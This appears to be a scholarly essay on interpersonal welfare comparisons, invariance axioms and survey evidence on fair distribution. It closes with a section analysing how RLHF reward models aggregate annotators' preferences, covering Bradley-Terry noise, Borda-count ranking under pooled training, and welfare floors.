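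Scale use can also vary over time and with education. Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, compared people's current ratings with their ratings of their own past. After correcting for changes in how people read the scale, they concluded that Americans' well-being rose substantially between the 1950s and the early 2000s. Their method assumes that people remember earlier feelings well enough. Barrington-Leigh (2024) found that some people use only a few prominent numbers on the scale, and that education and, to a lesser extent, income predict who does so. He argues that researchers have therefore underestimated how much income adds to well-being.

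### What evidence could settle

Existing methods can test whether people use numbers in the same way, but we need to put test questions to representative samples repeatedly over time. Benjamin and colleagues also asked people to rate their own height from 0 to 100 and to report it in ordinary units. Adjusting for differences in scale use strengthened the relation between the two answers, which is a good sign. The Nash product also requires a common zero. In a pilot survey of 128 people, Happier Lives Institute's *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?* found that the average respondent would be indifferent between living and dying at 1.3 out of 10. A much larger sample could show how much people differ on this.

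Even a perfect correction for how people use numbers would not show that two people with the same corrected answer feel the same. Someone who feels everything ten times as strongly would still see the circles as others do, and might rate her life against her own best and worst days. Physical evidence could narrow the possibilities. If similar injuries produced similar activity in similar nervous systems, and the same drugs reduced it by similar amounts, equal pain would be the simplest explanation. But that conclusion depends on something like Harsanyi's rule against hidden differences, which no experiment can test.

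Other parts of the dispute are ethical. Data on preferences can refute the claim that a group has a common unit in Caradonna and Raines's sense, but can't settle which unit to use when there are several. A survey also can't tell us whether fairness requires counting everyone's range equally. A utilitarian who accepts Sen's partial comparisons needs to learn much less from the evidence. To rank policy A above policy B, she only has to rule out that a unit of person 1's welfare is worth three or more of the others' units.

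## Does the choice of scale really fix the rule?

Even if we knew exactly which comparisons of welfare are sound, it is unclear how much this would tell us about the right rule. The theorems in earlier sections get from sound comparisons to a rule through invariance axioms. If everyone's welfare is measured on a common ratio scale, for example, the axiom requires that doubling all the numbers leave the ranking unchanged. This seems harmless when the numbers double only because we have halved the unit, but they also double when everyone really becomes twice as well off.

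Sen pointed this out in 1977, in a passage that Morreau and Weymark quote. He thought the axiom reasonable for a change of unit but "quite a restriction" for a general increase in welfare, since a ranking may depend on how well off people are overall. Because welfare has no natural unit, the axiom covers both cases, and Sen did not propose a way to separate them.

### An example with a minimum

Morreau and Weymark show how the axiom can exclude a sensible response to a real change. Suppose we measure welfare by life expectancy, and a planner choosing between two policies regards 25 years as the minimum acceptable. She compares totals if everyone reaches this minimum under both policies, and otherwise compares the worse-off person under each.

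| Situation | x | y | Minimum | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first, in years | (40, 70) | (50, 50) | 25 | x |
| After everyone's life expectancy halves, in years | (20, 35) | (25, 25) | 25 | y |
| The same lives as in the row above, in half-years | (40, 70) | (50, 50) | 50 | y |

The planner's change of mind in the second row is easy to defend, because x now leaves someone below the minimum. But a social welfare functional takes only the welfare numbers as input, and these are the same in the first and third rows, so it must rank x above y in both. If the change from years to half-years cannot affect the ranking, the functional must also rank x above y in the second row, despite that person's shortfall.

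### Making the scale part of the input

Morreau and Weymark solve this by adding the scale to the input. A scale specifies which numbers are possible and what they mean, much as a grading guide defines what kind of work deserves an A. A profile of 40 years then differs from one of 40 half-years. They apply Pareto indifference and independence only to profiles that use the same scales, and prove a new welfarism theorem with a separate social welfare ordering for each choice of scales.

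The invariance axiom now only connects these orderings. If the ordering for years uses a minimum of 25, the ordering for half-years must use 50. We can choose any ordering for years that satisfies our other conditions, and the axiom then determines the orderings for all other scales. For instance, d'Aspremont and Gevers's conditions no longer single out the sum. When everyone uses the same scale, anonymity and strong Pareto require only that the ordering treat people alike and favor gains to anyone.

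Morreau and Weymark also escape Arrow's theorem, even when welfare is ordinal and not comparable between people. They explain that the interpretation of the welfare numbers provides information that people's rankings lack. This makes the escape less surprising, since specifying what a welfare of 7 means for each of two people comes close to comparing their welfare.

### Quantities instead of numbers

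Nebel (2021), in *Utils and Shmutils*, objects that Morreau and Weymark have given up on finding one rule that ranks distributions whatever unit we use. He proposes that the rule take quantities such as "2 utils" as inputs instead of numbers. He argues that a person's welfare, like her mass, is not a number. If both were numbers, it would make sense to ask whether her welfare is greater than her mass, but it doesn't.

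In the example, the planner's minimum is then 25 years, or 50 half-years. Changing the unit changes how we write the minimum and everyone's life expectancy, but not the quantities themselves. Halving everyone's life expectancy shortens their lives but leaves the minimum at 25 years. A single rule therefore gives the planner's answer in all three rows.

Constants with units are common in physics. The gravitational constant, for example, relates the force between two bodies to their masses and the distance between them. Such constants don't imply that any unit is physically privileged.

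Nebel also gives an example about trees, which I adapt with smaller numbers. Suppose that trees start at 1 metre and double in height every year. Ann grows one tree for one year and another for two, and Bob grows both of his for a year and nine months. Bob's trees are taller on average, at about 3.4 metres to Ann's 3. If every tree grows for four times as long, Ann's average is 136 metres and Bob's is 128. This reversal shows that the law of growth contains a fixed period, the time a tree takes to double, not that the year is the one correct unit of time.

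The Kolm–Pollak orderings work in the same way. Ranking the three policies by the sum of −2^(−u) gave B, C, A, but dividing all the numbers by 10 changed this to A, B, C. In Nebel's version, the exponent is −u divided by a fixed amount of welfare, say 1 util. A small gain counts twice as much for someone who is worse off by this amount. If we switch to a unit ten times as large, the same amount is written as 0.1 and the ranking is still B, C, A. If everyone's welfare really falls to a tenth, the ranking becomes A, B, C, because the differences between people are now small compared with 1 util.

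### What the axiom excludes

Nebel's proposal matters most to prioritarians who think that some lives are worse than nothing. They cannot combine a common ratio scale with their other conditions, including continuity. Nebel proves this directly, using a case with four people.

1. By continuity, there is some positive number w such that (1, −w, 0, 0) is exactly as good as (0, 0, 0, 0).
2. By invariance, (2, −2w, 0, 0) is also as good as (0, 0, 0, 0).
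3. Now move 1 unit from the first person to the third, and w units from the fourth to the second. The result is (1, −w, 1, −w), which is better by the Pigou–Dalton principle.
4. But by anonymity and separability, giving 1 and −w to the last two people makes no difference either, so (1, −w, 1, −w) is only as good as (0, 0, 0, 0). This is a contradiction.

Prioritarians could restrict their rule to choices in which every life is worth living, but Nebel replies that a government can never be certain of that. He finds their ethical conditions more compelling than the invariance axiom, but grants that one can reasonably deny some of them.

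The axiom also excludes some views about inequality. Serge-Christophe Kolm described how the French strikes of May 1968 ended with an equal percentage raise for everyone. Laborers on 80 pounds a month received 10 more, executives on 800 received 100 more, and the radicals felt cheated. Someone who applies the radicals' view to welfare thinks that multiplying everyone's welfare by the same number can increase inequality. She might judge (0, 4) and (1, 1) equally good but, when both are multiplied by 25, prefer (25, 25) to (0, 100). This view may be wrong, but it is hard to believe that the lack of a natural unit of welfare refutes it.

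### Doing without numbers

Nebel goes further in *Ethics without numbers* and removes the numbers from Sen's framework. A profile now assigns each person a degree of goodness for each alternative, and these degrees are not numbers. We specify the informational basis directly, by saying which relations hold between the degrees. We might say only that some are higher than others, or also that one difference is larger than another, or that we can add them. We also say whether these relations hold between different people's degrees of goodness. The welfarism theorem still holds, but since there are no longer any numbers to rewrite, a transformation of the degrees of goodness is a real change in how well off people are.

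For each basis he considers, Nebel then finds a rule that uses only the permitted comparisons but violates the corresponding invariance axiom.

Under level comparability, we can pick a level of welfare, prefer whichever alternative has more people above it, and use leximin to break ties. If the level lies between 5 and 8 on the scale of our example, policies A and B each have two people above it and C has none. Leximin favors B over A, so the ranking is B, A, C. This rule satisfies strong Pareto, anonymity and separability, so we are not limited to d'Aspremont and Gevers's choice between leximin and leximax. Applying the level requires only knowing who is above it. Similarly, a rock collector can insist on minerals harder than quartz, even though the usual scale of hardness only ranks minerals.

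Under cardinal full comparability, we can give more weight to gains below some level than to gains above it. Suppose the level is 6 and gains below it count four times as much. Measured from 6, the weighted totals are −6 for A, −3 for B and −12 for C, so B is best. If we move the zero of the scale so that every number rises by 10, the level becomes 16 and B is still best. If everyone really gains 10, the level stays at 6, nobody is below it and A is best. The rule satisfies all of Maskin's conditions except invariance.

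Even without comparisons between people, we can avoid a dictator by choosing a separate level for each person, ranking outcomes by how many people are above their own levels, and letting person 1 break ties. Nebel argues that this doesn't compare people's welfare, just as we can count the objects that are either hotter than boiling water or heavier than a kilogram without comparing heat with weight. But the rule does treat each person's crossing their own level as equally important, and someone has to choose levels for which this is plausible. Baccelli's point that equivalent-income rules must compare something about people seems to apply here too.

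The derivation of the sum under unit comparability has a different problem. If we cannot compare people's levels of welfare, we cannot meaningfully swap them, so the usual anonymity condition has no content. Nebel replaces it with a condition on gains and losses that ignores who gets which. Suppose that moving from x to y gives person 1 a gain of 4 and person 2 a loss of 4. Moving back gives person 2 the gain and person 1 the loss. If either move were an improvement, the other would be too, so x and y are equally good. Together with strong Pareto, the new condition yields the utilitarian ranking without any invariance axiom. But it is close to the incremental equity condition of Blackorby and colleagues, and an egalitarian will reject it for the same reason.

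None of this defends a rule whose ranking depends on an arbitrary choice of unit. Two analysts who describe the same facts in different units must still reach the same ranking, as Morreau, Weymark and Nebel all accept.

We can no longer infer the rule from the scale alone. A common ratio scale does not show that a prioritarian must use an Atkinson ordering, and unit comparability does not show that we must add up welfare. The theorems are still valid, but their invariance axioms are ethical assumptions that need their own defence. Arguments that do not use these axioms, such as Harsanyi's theorem for the sum or Hammond's equity condition for leximin, are unaffected.

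### Welfare that can be added like length

In *Extensive measurement in social choice*, Nebel starts from Arrow's complaint that utilitarians have nothing to add up, and asks what would follow if they did. We can add lengths because we can lay rods end to end. We might similarly add welfare by joining periods of pleasure or pain, or whole periods of history, one after another.

The ranking of such combinations must be complete and transitive, and it must satisfy three further conditions. How we group the parts must not matter. Joining the same thing to both sides of a comparison must leave the ranking unchanged. And if one thing is better than another, enough repetitions of the difference between them must outweigh any other difference. We can then represent the ranking by numbers that add up when we join things, and only the unit is arbitrary. Nebel thinks it is an open question whether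 welfare meets these conditions.

If each person's welfare has an additive structure, we know how many times better one alternative is than another for that person, even if we cannot compare welfare between people. Nebel therefore weakens Arrow's independence condition to let the social ranking use these ratios. Some rules then satisfy strong Pareto without a dictator, but none of them also satisfies anonymity. If the social ranking must have the same additive structure, only dictatorships satisfy weak Pareto.

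If welfare can be compared between people, the result is *classical utilitarianism*, which ranks alternatives by total welfare even if they contain different numbers of people. It is the only rule that satisfies weak Pareto, anonymity and a suitable independence condition and makes the social ranking additive. Nebel does not assume any invariance axiom. The invariance axioms behind the older derivations would exclude classical utilitarianism if we applied them to populations of different sizes. For example, one person at 3 has less total welfare than two people at 2, but if we subtract 2 from each person's welfare, one person at 1 has more than two people at 0.

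A prioritarian will reject the assumption that the social ranking is additive. Suppose that one future would add (1, 9) to two people's welfare and another would add (4, 4). If neither person has any prior welfare, the sum of square roots ranks the futures equally. If person 1 has already had 8 units and person 2 none, the lifetime totals are (9, 9) and (12, 4), and the sum of square roots favors the first. This violates additivity, which requires the ranking to stay the same when the same past is added to both futures.

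Nebel suggests that the past should matter only through its effects on people who are alive now or later. The prioritarian can answer that person 1's good past is such an effect. In d'Aspremont and Gevers's theorem, too, adding 8 to person 1's welfare in both alternatives could not change the ranking, but that was supposed to follow from the limits of measurement, whereas here it is explicitly a claim about what matters.

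### What could fix the constant?

The best defence of the invariance axioms is that nothing about welfare seems to fix a constant, such as a threshold, at 25 utils instead of 50. If we doubled everyone's welfare, the same people would be better off than others, by the same ratios, and no amount of welfare is special in itself. In *Ethics without numbers*, Nebel generalises this into the principle that any transformation that preserves every relation between degrees of welfare must also preserve the social ranking. This principle implies all the usual invariance axioms.

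One argument for the principle assumes that we can tell how well off someone is only by comparing her with other people or with other lives she might have had. If so, we could never find out whether everyone has twice the welfare we think, and if the ranking depended on this, we could not know it either. Nebel answers that some truths about value may be unknowable, and that we would still know many rankings, such as those that follow from strong Pareto.

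A bolder argument denies that the two cases differ, just as some philosophers deny that everything could have been twice as massive. Nebel replies that we can tell which changes are undetectable in physics because we already know the laws, whereas in ethics the laws are in dispute. Confidence that one alternative is better than another could be evidence about how well off people are.

He accepts that a theory without special amounts of welfare is simpler, and that this counts in its favor. But an Atkinson ordering also has a constant, the inequality aversion parameter η, which the scale of welfare does not determine either. η is a pure number, whereas the Kolm–Pollak constant is an amount of welfare.

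We can specify a difference in well-being without a natural unit by comparing conditions in people's lives. A defender of the Kolm–Pollak orderings could say, for example, that gains should count twice as much for someone who is worse off by the difference between good health and constant back pain. Other people will choose a different condition, and measurement can't settle the choice as it can settle the value of the gravitational constant. But people who use Atkinson orderings disagree about η in much the same way.

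The constant is harder to use in practice. Suppose an analyst's data show that one person is twice as well off as another, but not whether either has a good life. She cannot apply a minimum or a Kolm–Pollak ordering until someone finds out where the lives that define the constant lie on her scale. Until then, she has to choose among rules that use only ratios, even if she thinks the correct rule contains a fixed amount of welfare.

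## What people judge to be a fair distribution

Measurement can't settle the value of η or the threshold below which welfare counts for more, so one could ask people which distributions they find fair. Their answers also bear on whether anything besides welfare should count.

### The same numbers as needs and as tastes

Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984), in *On Dividing Justly*, asked people to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados justly between Jones and Smith, who could not trade afterwards. In the first version, both want the fruit only for a vitamin. Jones's body gets 100 milligrams from each grapefruit and nothing from avocados, while Smith's gets 50 from each grapefruit and each avocado. In the second version, Jones would pay up to $1.00 a pound for grapefruit but detests avocados, and Smith would pay up to 50 cents a pound for either. In the third, nobody knows how much of the vitamin the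 fruit contains, but Jones believes each grapefruit has 100 milligrams and avocados have none, while Smith believes each grapefruit and each avocado has 50.

Most respondents were applicants to the Hebrew University, aged about 18 to 23. At the end of the entrance examination, each had five minutes to answer one question by choosing one of five divisions or suggesting another. The table shows their choices, with grapefruit listed before avocados.

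| Jones gets | Smith gets | Resulting amounts | Needs (163 people) | Tastes (122) | Beliefs (145) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 600, 600 | 8% | 9% | 34% |
| 6, 0 | 6, 12 | 600, 900 | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| 8, 0 | 4, 12 | 800, 800 | 82% | 28% | 51% |
| 9, 0 | 3, 12 | 900, 750 | 8% | 24% | 4% |
| 12, 0 | 0, 12 | 1,200, 600 | 2% | 35% | 7% |

Maximin selects the third division, and both the sum and the Nash product select the last. Nearly everyone chose the maximin division when the numbers stood for needs, but the last division was the most popular when they stood for tastes. Professional economists and graduate students in Israel and the United States answered the needs version in almost the same way as the applicants.

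Respondents to the beliefs version disagreed about whether to go by the facts or by what each recipient thinks he has received. In another question about beliefs, a man leaves $1,000 to two sons who don't speak to each other. One is convinced that the estate is worth $1,200, the other that it is worth $800. Of 62 respondents, 52 per cent would give each son $500, and 48 per cent would give $600 to the first and $400 to the second, so that each believes he got half.

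If the numbers measure welfare, a welfarist rule must choose the same division in the first two versions. Gaertner (2011), in *A Questionnaire-Experimental Study of Equity Evaluations Over Time*, therefore treats the result as evidence against welfarism. The result fits Rawls's and Dworkin's views on expensive tastes.

A welfarist can reply that the numbers don't measure all of anyone's welfare. Someone who likes fruit presumably has a decent life without it, whereas a person's health may depend on the vitamin. A prioritarian with η = 10 chooses 800 each if the amounts in the table are all the welfare that Jones and Smith have. If each already has 10,000 units, she gives Jones all the grapefruit, because the two are then almost equally well off whatever she does. So she could agree with the most popular answer in both versions while considering only welfare.

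Yaari and Bar-Hillel also compared two questions about needs. In the new one, Jones needs one vitamin, which only grapefruit contain, and half a milligram of a second vitamin to absorb each milligram of the first. Smith needs only the second, which only avocados contain. The possible pairs of amounts are the same as before, but only 37 per cent of 110 respondents chose 800 milligrams each, and 38 per cent chose 1,200 for Jones and 600 for Smith. The second choice gives Jones all the grapefruit, which are useless to Smith, and splits the avocados equally. Respondents may have cared about how the fruit was divided as well as the effects of the division. Jones and Smith now need different vitamins, however, which weakens the comparison because 800 milligrams of one may not be worth as much as 800 of the other. Yaari and Bar-Hillel also mistakenly left out the division with 900 and 750.

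One could keep most of the theory by applying maximin to needs and the sum to tastes. But Yaari and Bar-Hillel doubt that we can always tell needs from tastes, and cite Dworkin's example of a sculptor who requires very expensive materials. Bar-Hillel and Yaari repeat the point in *Judgments of Distributive Justice* (1992), after further surveys. People gave more to whoever benefited less from a good when it met a need, and more to whoever benefited more when it gave pleasure.

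### How much inequality aversion the answers imply

In two more versions of the needs question, Smith's body gets only 20 or 9.1 milligrams of the vitamin from each fruit. Jones now loses much more if both men get equal amounts of the vitamin. He would get 400 milligrams in the first case and 200 in the second, although he could have 1,200. In another version of the tastes question, Smith would pay only 20 cents a pound.

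Yaari and Bar-Hillel did not estimate the inequality aversion parameter η, but we can calculate which values of η would lead someone to each answer if she applied an Atkinson ordering to the amounts. The table gives the share of respondents in each range.

| Version | People | All grapefruit to Jones | Something in between | Equal amounts | Fits no η |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs, 50 | 163 | 2% (η below 1.6) | 8% | 82% (η above 7.8) | 8% |
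| Needs, 20 | 146 | 3% (below 1.3) | 11% | 82% (above 7.2) | 4% |
| Needs, 9.1 | 52 | 12% (below 1.2) | 33% | 38% (above 4.4) | 17% |
| Tastes, 50 | 122 | 35% (below 1.6) | 24% | 28% (above 7.8) | 13% |
| Tastes, 20 | 102 | 47% (below 1.3) | 35% | 6% (above 7.2) | 12% |

Estimates of η range from below 1.2 to above 7.8, and most of this variation depends on how the question describes the numbers. By comparison, UNDP's inequality adjustment uses an η of 1.

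Even the answers about needs are inconsistent. If 82 per cent of people had an η above 7.2, at least that many should have chosen equal amounts in the version with 9.1, where an η of 4.4 is enough, but only 38 per cent did. Each group answered one question, so the groups may have differed, but Yaari and Bar-Hillel assigned the questions arbitrarily and the gap is too large to be explained by a sample of 52. A Kolm–Pollak ordering fits only if more than two fifths of people have a γ between about 0.017 and 0.019 per milligram, which is hard to believe. More likely, many respondents support equality until the other person has to give up too much for it. They may also have treated the question as a puzzle, since 800 each looks more like the solution to an examination problem than 200 each does.

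### Adding people who lose

Hammond's equity axiom favors the worse-off person in a two-person conflict. To test it, Gaertner asked economics and business students at Osnabrück in Germany whether a small society should spend a sum of money on helping a disabled person or on educating an intelligent child. The help would teach the disabled person basic skills, so that she would no longer depend entirely on others in daily life. Gaertner told the students that the child would be better off than the disabled person whichever option the society chose. Gaertner then supposed that the same money could educate two children, then three, then four.

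| Year | Students | Chose the disabled person over one child | Chose her over any number up to four | Switched to the children at some point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 65 | 92.3% | 72.3% | 19.8% |
| 1990 | 93 | 90.3% | 58.1% | 32.1% |
| 1993 | 81 | 87.7% | 49.4% | 38.3% |
| 2002 | 80 | 87.5% | 40.0% | 46.3% |
| 2003 | 99 | 85.9% | 32.3% | 51.5% |

The great majority agreed with Hammond's axiom when only one child would lose. But together with the other conditions for leximin, the axiom favors the disabled person over any number of children. A student who switches to the children as their number grows must therefore reject the axiom or one of the other conditions, most likely the axiom for larger groups. In 2003, 24 per cent switched at two children and another 23 per cent at three. A utilitarian who thinks that the disabled person would gain one and a half times as much as each child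 would switch at two. The questions described only who was better off than whom, so we can't tell how large the students imagined the gains to be.

Gaertner concludes that unconditional support for the worst off declined, and a regression controlling for age, gender, work experience and parents' occupation confirmed this. Gaertner and Jungeilges (1999), in *Evaluation via Extended Orderings*, report two groups from 1994 that the table omits. These groups, of 65 and 63 students, answered the same question, and 61.5 and 60.3 per cent chose the disabled person every time. Gaertner left them out because he had no personal details about the students. With them included, support falls until 1993, rises in 1994 and falls again by 2002, so the case for a lasting change depends heavily on the last two samples. Gaertner suggests that worries about underfunded universities and Germany's poor results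 in international school tests may have made education seem more important, in which case the students' view of priority for the worse off need not have changed.

The answers also varied with what was at stake. In one of Gaertner and Jungeilges's six situations, an urgent need competed with other people's wish for fine wine. Between 94 and 100 per cent of each German group put the need first, however many wine lovers lost. When the choice was between hungry people in Africa and an environmental programme in Germany that the students could expect to benefit from, only 49 to 66 per cent chose the hungry, even at the first step.

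The largest difference was between countries. In 1997–98, 67 students in the Baltic states answered the same questions. Only 3 per cent chose the disabled person over any number of children, and 24 per cent chose the children from the start. Gaertner and Jungeilges point to the Soviet period's lack of concern for disabled people and to the pressure to catch up economically. They also found more inconsistent answers, such as switching to the children and back, and the students had read the questions in English, so some of the difference may come from misunderstanding. In *Equity, Responsibility and the Cultural Dimension* (2007), Gaertner and Schwettmann used similar questions in Germany, Austria and Slovenia over fifteen years and found some convergence between countries. Respondents also cared whether a particular person was responsible for the situation, which is another fact that welfare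 numbers leave out.

### Choosing without knowing one's own place

People in these studies judged other people's lives. Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about what people would choose if they did not know their own position, and Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, turned the question into an experiment with students in groups of five. The students studied four principles for choosing an income distribution:

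- make the lowest income as high as possible
- make the average income as high as possible
- make the average as high as possible, provided that nobody falls below a floor
- make the average as high as possible, provided that the gap between top and bottom stays within a limit.

Each group then discussed the principles and, in most experiments, had to agree on one unanimously. The experimenters selected a distribution that fitted the group's principle, assigned each member an income from it at random, and paid them accordingly. If the group did not agree, the experimenters picked a distribution at random.

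Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer ran 98 experiments at universities in Canada, the United States and Poland. Of the 81 groups that chose a principle for distributing income, only one chose to maximize the lowest income, and ten chose to maximize the average. About three quarters chose to maximize the average while guaranteeing a minimum income. Students argued that this minimum would protect the poor without removing the incentive to work. One said he wanted to be rich, "but I don't want the feeling that there are people hungry."

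Another team replicated the experiment in Poland, and the floor was the favorite there too. All seven groups that failed to agree were Polish, but we can infer little about Polish students from this, because their discussions stopped after five minutes, while North American groups could continue for as long as anyone wished.

Groups that agreed on the principle could still choose different distributions, because the choice depends on the floor. If the three policies in our example were income distributions, a floor of 1 would select A, a floor of 3 would select B and a floor of 5 would select C. The average floor was between about $10,300 and $11,300 a year at the three North American universities, close to the $10,000 poverty line that the experimenters assumed, but about $19,700 in Poland. Different groups at the same university also set very different floors. A fixed floor is the kind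 of constant that the invariance axioms exclude, although here it is an amount of income, not welfare.

Frohlich and Oppenheimer count the result against both Rawls and Harsanyi, but it is stronger evidence against Rawls's prediction. Harsanyi expected people to maximize average *utility*, not average income. If someone's utility is the logarithm of her income, she prefers an equal chance of each income in B to an equal chance of each income in A, though A has the higher average income. Choosing a floor could be a rough way to maximize average utility. Rawls could object that the students knew their own characters and tastes, and were choosing a small payment, not the institutions under which they would spend their lives.

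### Whether popular judgments are evidence

These studies can show which axioms people accept, at least in simple cases, and sometimes that people accept an axiom but reject what follows from it. Yaari and Bar-Hillel think we should test a theory of justice this way, revising its axioms when its recommendations differ greatly from people's considered judgments, until further changes would do more harm than good. Rawls called the end of this process *reflective equilibrium*. Frohlich and Oppenheimer go further, arguing that philosophers have failed to agree for two thousand years because none of them can foresee what people with different lives would accept after talking to each other, which experiments can reveal.

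The opposing view is that a majority can be wrong about justice, as majorities often have been. If 72 per cent of students in one year and 32 per cent in another would always help the disabled person, we can't tell from those figures which year's students were right. People's judgments may also reflect their interests. Barr, Burns and colleagues (2011) ran experiments in Oxford and Cape Town in which participants divided money among others who had either earned their initial amounts or received them at random. Relatively well-off participants paid more attention to the initial amounts if people had earned them, but relatively poor participants did not.

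Frohlich and Oppenheimer designed their experiment to remove this bias. They accept that near consensus is not enough on its own, and that the groups' choices have ethical weight only to the extent that the conditions made the students reason impartially. But someone has to decide which conditions count as impartial, and a survey can't settle that, because its respondents would also have to be answering under impartial conditions.

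Yaari and Bar-Hillel also allow that at some point we should keep the theory and reject the judgments that conflict with it. One possible case in their data is the 17 per cent of respondents who gave each person six of both fruits when Smith got 9.1 milligrams of the vitamin from each fruit. Giving Jones's avocados to Smith would have helped Smith without hurting Jones. Almost everyone who works on social welfare functions would call this choice a mistake, not a reason to give up strong Pareto. A utilitarian could say the same about the 82 per cent who chose equal amounts of the vitamin, but would need an argument for it.

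## Preference data in AI training and the rules it supports

Developers of AI systems also ask large numbers of people for judgments, and use those judgments to decide how a system should treat everyone. The usual method for chatbots is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People see two answers to the same question and choose one. The developer fits a *reward model*, which gives each answer a number, to predict these choices, and then trains the chatbot to produce answers with high numbers. When people want different answers, each number has to reflect some combination of their interests. Which combinations make sense depends on what a choice between two answers reveals about those interests.

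### What a choice between two answers reveals

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula. If a person's rewards for answers x and y are u(x) and u(y), she chooses x with probability e^u(x) / (e^u(x) + e^u(y)), which equals 1 / (1 + e^(u(y) − u(x))). The probability therefore depends only on the difference in reward. She chooses x half the time if the rewards are equal, 73 per cent of the time if x's reward is higher by 1, 88 per cent if it is higher by 2 and 95 per cent if it is higher by 3.

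Adding a constant to all of a person's rewards doesn't change any of these predictions, so we can't determine her zero from her choices. We infer the size of a difference between rewards from how consistently she chooses. The formula treats each choice as a comparison of true rewards plus random noise, and the amount of noise is the unit. We can therefore compare one person's differences with another's only if we assume that everyone answers with equal noise. If person 1 is distracted and her answers are twice as noisy as person 2's, then her choosing y 88 per cent of the time reflects a difference of 4 on person 2's scale, not 2.

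Suppose the fitted rewards for x and y are 0 and 2 for person 1, and 4 and 1 for person 2. The table shows what happens when we rewrite person 1's rewards. Each cell gives the number for x, then the number for y.

| Person 1's rewards | Person 1 | Person 2 | Lowest | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As fitted | 0, 2 | 4, 1 | 0, 1 | 4, 3 |
| Plus 4 | 4, 6 | 4, 1 | 4, 1 | 8, 7 |
| Doubled | 0, 4 | 4, 1 | 0, 1 | 4, 5 |

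Both rows predict the same choices, but maximin picks y in the first and x in the second. The sum picks x in both. But if person 1 answers with twice the noise, we should double her rewards, and the sum then picks y. If we assume equal noise, the data therefore give us unit comparability, which supports the sum but not maximin. Without that assumption, they give only cardinal non-comparability, which supports neither.

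The assumption that annotators' choices are equally noisy is hard to defend, because people differ in how tired, expert or hurried they are. Someone who answers carelessly gets estimated rewards that are close together, so she has little weight in the sum of rewards even if the answers matter a lot to her. Someone who always chooses the answer she prefers reveals only a ranking, which is the information Arrow allowed. To compare strength of preference, a developer could replace noise with a common transfer of the kind Caradonna and Raines describe, such as a small payment offered with one of the answers, though a pound means more to a poor annotator than to a rich one.

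### Pooled training and the Borda count

Developers often fit one reward model to all annotators' choices, which avoids comparing the annotators explicitly. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this method still combines preferences by a rule. If the developer draws the pairs of answers at random, the fitted rewards rank answers by Borda count, which is the average share of choices an answer wins against the others.

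The reason is that, at the best fit, the model's predicted share for each answer has to match the observed share. An answer with a higher reward has a higher predicted share against every opponent, so ranking answers by reward gives the same order as ranking them by share. (In practice, developers also penalize large rewards, but this doesn't affect the order.)

Suppose that 60 per cent of people get a welfare of 3 from answer x, 1 from y and 0 from z, while the other 40 per cent get 0, 1 and 0.5. Each person always chooses the answer that gives her more welfare. A majority prefers x to both y and z, and x also has the highest average welfare, 1.8 compared with 1 for y. But x wins 60 per cent of its comparisons, while y wins 40 per cent against x and all of them against z, an average of 70 per cent. The reward model, which follows the Borda count, therefore ranks y first. If the developer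 had left z out of the data, the model would have ranked x above y. Because the Borda count violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, the ranking depends on which answers the developer included.

The Borda count also ignores how much better one answer is than another for a given person. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot helps students apply to college, and most of its users come from rich families. These students slightly prefer answers that omit the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less, even though some poorer students need to know about it to go to college.

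Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if each choice shows only which answer is better for an unidentified person, even unlimited data can't always determine which answer has the higher average welfare. For example, a 60 per cent majority for x looks the same in the data whether x would mildly annoy the minority or ruin them. Better model fitting therefore can't solve the problem in general. The researchers also point out that giving full weight to strong preferences could be dangerous if the people who hold them are extremists.

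Noisy choices contain more information, but pooled training makes poor use of it. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example in which 70 per cent of people gain 1 from an answer and the rest lose a larger amount. If that loss is 10, average welfare falls by 2.3. The first group chooses the answer 73 per cent of the time and the second almost never, so the answer wins about 51 per cent of all choices and gets a positive reward. Increasing the loss further barely changes that share or the reward.

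Aouad and colleagues prove that, for normally distributed data, the pooled reward is a weighted average of individual rewards that gives less weight to people with firmer preferences. A person's weight depends on the variance of her choices. That variance is 0.25 for someone undecided and less than 0.05 for someone who chooses one answer 95 per cent of the time.

They propose fitting the reward model to agree with the majority on as many pairs as possible. If people's welfare is distributed symmetrically around the average, the majority always prefers the answer with the higher average welfare, so the method ranks answers by total welfare. In simulations with artificial annotators modeled on real people, it reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12 to 8 per cent of comparisons. The simulations did not assume symmetry, which is encouraging, but without symmetry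 the method can still go wrong, as in the example above, where it would side with the 51 per cent.

Aouad and colleagues explicitly base their average on the assumptions that everyone answers with the same amount of noise and that an outside option is worth zero to everybody. If the outside option is getting no answer, the second assumption treats no answer as equally bad for a bored user and a desperate one. The sum doesn't need the second assumption, but maximin would.

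### Welfare functions for annotators and groups

Developers who know which person made each choice can fit a reward model for each person and then apply a welfare function. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) measures each person's welfare relative to a random choice between two answers. If she prefers answer x by d and the system chooses x with probability p, her welfare is d(p − ½). Adding a constant to her rewards does not change d, so it does not affect her welfare. Everyone's welfare is zero under the random choice, so a negative value means that a person is harmed relative to it. Comparing the size of gains and losses across people still requires assuming that their choices are equally noisy.

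Suppose a system faces two questions. On the first, person 1 prefers y by 4 and person 2 prefers x by 3, as in the last row of the table. On the second, person 1 prefers the first answer by 5 and person 2 prefers the second by 1.

1. The sum favors person 1 on both questions. Her welfare is then 2 + 2.5 = 4.5, and person 2's is −1.5 − 0.5 = −2.
2. Now add a *floor* of zero, so that nobody may do worse than under random choice. The best the system can do is to give person 1's answer to the second question and choose x with probability 2/3 on the first.
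3. Person 2's welfare is then 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and person 1's is about 1.8. The total falls from 2.5 to 1.8.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a floor always has the same effect as giving the people it protects extra weight in the sum. Here person 2's weight rises to 4/3, the value at which the gains and losses on the first question balance.

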